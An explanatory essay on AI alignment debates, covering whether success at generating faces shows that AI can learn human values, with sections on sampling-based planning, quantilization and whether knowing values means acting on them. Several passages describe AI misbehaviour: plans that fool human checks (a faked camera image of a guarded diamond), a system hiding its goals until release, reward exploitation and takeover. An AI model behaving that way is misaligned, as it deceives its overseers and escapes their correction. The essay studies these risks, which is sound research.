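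People are also better at judging faces than plans. A picture that looks like a face to everyone is a success, because it only has to look like a face. A plan can look good and still turn out badly, so a system trained on human approval may learn to produce plans that merely look good. In a standard AI safety example, a machine has to keep a diamond in a vault. If people check on the diamond through a camera, a convincing picture of it on the screen gets as much approval as the diamond itself. Even a reader who found Grace's argument persuasive agreed that this was an important difference between the two tasks.

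This objection seems to me the one that the evidence about faces does least to answer.

 

People who judge a portrait can see all of it, so success at generating portraits can't show what happens when the important facts are hidden from the judges.

### Planning by sampling

Grace's defenders answered that a machine could plan the way a diffusion model draws. Instead of searching for the top-rated plan, it would draw plans from a learned distribution of plausible ones, leaning toward those with good ratings. Text-to-image generators already do something similar when they combine a sense of what pictures look like with a push toward the words of the request. One way to write the compromise is

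$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p(x)$ is how typical plan $x$ is, $r(x)$ is its rating, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the system is. With a very large $\beta$, the ratings hardly matter and the system produces typical plans. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it simply takes the plan with the highest rating.

Suppose a bad plan has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and is rated 20 points above all the others, which have equal ratings. With $\beta = 10$, the system chooses the bad plan about 7 times in a million. With $\beta = 1$, it chooses it 99.8 percent of the time. Sampling therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on how much weight the system gives the rating.

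A related proposal, quantilization, puts a firm limit on the damage. The system ranks plans by rating and picks at random from the best 1 percent of what $p$ would produce. No plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under $p$, so the one-in-a-million mistake has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen. Critics reply that some dangerous plans are not that rare. A person might plausibly try to build a machine that maximises without restraint, and such a plan could also get a high rating.

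Their broader complaint is that staying close to typical examples limits what a system can achieve. This does no harm with portraits, because a good portrait is a typical one. But the best futures may look strange to people today, and a system that only imitates human plans would also repeat human mistakes. Defenders reply that the plausible plans could come from a machine's own simulations instead of human examples, which would let it find new ones. The rating would then have to be accurate for plans unlike those it was trained on. Defenders would keep retraining it as the planner improves, and they are encouraged that networks could recognise images very well long before they could generate realistic ones.

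On this view, the failure to worry about is a perfectly realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse when someone asked for a happy person, rather than a grotesque face. Making the picture more realistic would not fix this, but a better way to judge what it shows might.

*imitation learning is probably existentially safe* takes the case for sampling furthest, arguing that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be a poor imitation. The argument applies to systems that only imitate, and the paper accepts that other kinds of AI are a cause for concern. The argument also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in situations unlike the training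 examples. The face experiments offer limited reassurance about this, since most of them tested models on the same kind of aligned portraits used in training.

### Knowing values and acting on them

Other critics argued that the comparison missed the real difficulty, which is getting an AI to care about human values. They took it for granted that a highly capable AI would understand those values, just as it would understand chemistry. Soares raised a version of this objection, asking whether anyone can aim a system at a human concept once it has learned one.

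The two sides disagreed about whether this had always been the worry. Some critics recalled explaining for a decade that an AI would know human values and not care about them. Grace's defenders pointed to "Magical Categories", in which Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. AlphaZero later learned chess in roughly this way, from games against itself, so the passage suggests that in 2008 he doubted what such networks could learn at all. The defenders also stressed that developers need an accurate model of human values before any takeover by a superintelligence, since a model it works out afterward is no help. Deep learning makes building such a model in time look much more achievable than it did in 2008.

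The essay gives some support to both readings. The chess passage looks wrong in hindsight, and the success of face generators is evidence against the same doubt. The argument about smiles is stronger because it concerns what a system learns to pursue from a set of examples, and a system could pursue the wrong thing even if it knew what its makers meant. Chess is an easier case than values because its rules define a win exactly, so nobody had to teach AlphaZero what winning is.

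Grace's argument concerns a system's goals as well as its knowledge. She imagines training a system to have human-like goals, and she names two things that could make $d$ large. The first is a limited number of examples. The second is that training might accidentally produce a system with different goals, which understands its situation and behaves well only until people release it. If that danger is real, she writes, the system's values could be arbitrarily far from the intended ones. Learning faces is evidence about whether a limited number of examples is a problem, but not about whether a system would hide its goals, because a face generator has no goals to hide and its pictures are its only behaviour.

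Park and colleagues' small image model could draw women in hats long before it did so on request, so its ordinary behaviour didn't reveal everything it was able to do. The experiment shows that finding a concept inside a network and getting the network to use it can be separate problems. It can't show how a planning system would behave, because nothing in the model resembles a motive.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the preferences of a powerful AI might be so chaotic that repeating its training would give different results. A critic replied that deep learning is more regular than that, and that networks trained separately often develop matching internal representations. The two denoisers that drew the same faces after training on different photographs are an example of this regularity. But even with faces, how well β-VAEs and similar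 models separated features depended a good deal on their random starting points. Nobody has run a comparable test on the preferences of a powerful planner.

The same critic also noted that developers already shape language models using networks trained to predict human approval. He argued that it would be hard to explain why this works if the outcome of training were as unpredictable as the book implies. He did not claim that anyone knows how to train a system on the full range of human values.

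Others add that a model trained on human writing already has human concepts when its preferences form. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, if right, would support this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which rewarded animals for passing on their genes. But those animals had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty and kindness. Having these concepts does not guarantee that training will turn them into goals.

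How reassuring the example of faces is may come to depend on how developers train AI systems. A model trained mainly to predict what people wrote learns as a face generator does, and it is unlikely to leave out boredom because boredom appears throughout the data. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a system to earn as much reward as possible, which favors behavior that exploits any flaw in the reward. The critic who defended the regularity of deep learning expects that risk to grow as more of AI's abilities come from reinforcement learning and fewer from human examples.
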